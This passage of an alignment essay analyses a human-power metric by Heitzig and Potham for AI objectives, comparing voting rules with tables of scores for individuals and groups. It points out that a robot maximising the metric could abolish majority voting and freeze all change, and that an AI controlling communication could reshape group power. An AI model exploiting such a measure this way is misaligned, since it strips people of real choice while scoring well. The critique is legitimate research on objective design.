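- unanimity: log₂(1² + (1/16)²) = log₂ 1.004 = 0.006.

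With 101 voters, a voter gets their way under majority rule with probability 0.54, so their power is log₂(2 × 0.54²), or about −0.78 bits. Under unanimity, their power is almost exactly 0 bits, because they can guarantee a no but have almost no chance of getting a yes.

Squaring the chances causes this. Two goals with a one-half chance each add up to 1 before squaring but 1/2 afterwards, while one certain goal still counts as 1. Under majority rule, a voter's score falls below zero once their chance of being pivotal drops below about 0.41. That chance is 0.5 with three voters and 0.375 with five. With four voters, where a majority needs three votes, majority rule and unanimity tie.

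With a smaller ζ, unanimity overtakes majority rule only in a larger electorate. With five voters, ζ must be above about 1.83, and with 101 voters, above about 1.12. As the electorate grows, each voter's chance of getting their way under majority rule approaches one half, so unanimity eventually scores higher for any ζ above 1.

The next table gives totals with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. It also includes a rule whose outcome is always no. Totals fall as the number of people grows, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

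| Rule | 3 voters | 5 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | −1.42 | −2.40 | −7.44 |
| Unanimity | −1.50 | −2.32 | −6.66 |
| Always no | −1.58 | −2.32 | −6.66 |
| Dictatorship | −2.17 | −3.09 | −7.65 |
| Odd-or-even | −2.58 | −3.32 | −7.66 |

Heitzig and Potham also require every state of the world, including the one before the vote, to satisfy at least one goal. This requirement would add 1 to each voter's sum and prevent negative scores for individuals, but it wouldn't change the order of the rules in any column.

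One could defend the preference for unanimity as protection of each person's last choice. If people could lose their homes under a proposal, a guaranteed veto is worth much more to each of them than a slightly better than even chance of winning a vote. Heitzig and Potham justify their concern for the weakest by the idea of minimal rights, which also supports this defense.

But the measure doesn't reward vetoes. A rule that lets any one of the five members act for everyone gets the same score as unanimity, because each voter is then certain to get a yes and has 1 chance in 16 of getting a no. Under that rule, one person could take away everyone's homes. A rule that always gives a no scores almost as well as unanimity, although it leaves people no choice. A robot could therefore raise everyone's score from −0.08 to 0 by abolishing majority voting and never allowing any change.

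This is a flaw rather than defensible caution. Someone who wants a no under the always-no rule gets full credit for attaining their goal without doing anything to bring it about. The extra credit for certainty makes this worse, since a fixed outcome is completely certain. A score of 0 bits for a fixed outcome was meant to show that nobody has any power, but a majority voter who has some influence can score below 0.

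Setting ζ to 1 would make majority rule the best of these rules for any number of voters, but it would violate the reliability axiom. With four or more voters and ξ = 1, it would also give dictatorship a higher total than unanimity, because one person's full control would outweigh the tiny influence that unanimity gives everyone. Raising ξ to 4 puts unanimity back above dictatorship for five voters, but larger electorates need far higher values.

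### Counting the power of groups

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could calculate the total by combining the power of every group of people to attain shared goals, instead of only the power of individuals. They don't develop the idea, but it changes the result for votes.

Suppose each group of voters wants either a yes or a no, and its members all vote for that outcome while everyone else votes by coin toss. The table shows a group's power when there are five voters in total and ζ = 2. The last column combines all 31 possible groups, weighted equally, with ξ = 1.

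| Rule | One person | Two | Three | Four | All five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | −0.08 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4.31 |
| Unanimity | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1 | −4.84 |
| Odd-or-even | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −5.92 |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.95 |

Majority rule ranks first again, because any three of the five voters can get whatever they agree on. Under unanimity, even four people who want a change have only a 50% chance of getting it, because the fifth can stop them. With 101 voters, majority rule scores about one bit higher than unanimity, since a group of around half the voters almost always gets its way under majority rule and almost never gets a yes under unanimity. The scores for all five voters also show that they can get what they want under the odd-or-even rule if they all cooperate, but not when the outcome is always no.

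Group power depends on the assumption, which may be hard to justify, that the members of every group can find each other, agree on a goal and keep to the plan. People who have never met have little power as a group, whatever the voting rule. An AI system that controlled how they communicated could affect their power more than any change to the rule would, so its model of human behavior would have to include who can organize with whom.

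The weights are also a problem. A population of 101 people can form about 2.5 × 10³⁰ groups, and only 101 of them consist of a single person. If every group counts equally, each person's own power makes almost no difference to the total, and the formula no longer does much to protect the weakest individuals. A designer could give more weight to small groups, but with enough weight on individuals, unanimity would again score higher than majority rule.
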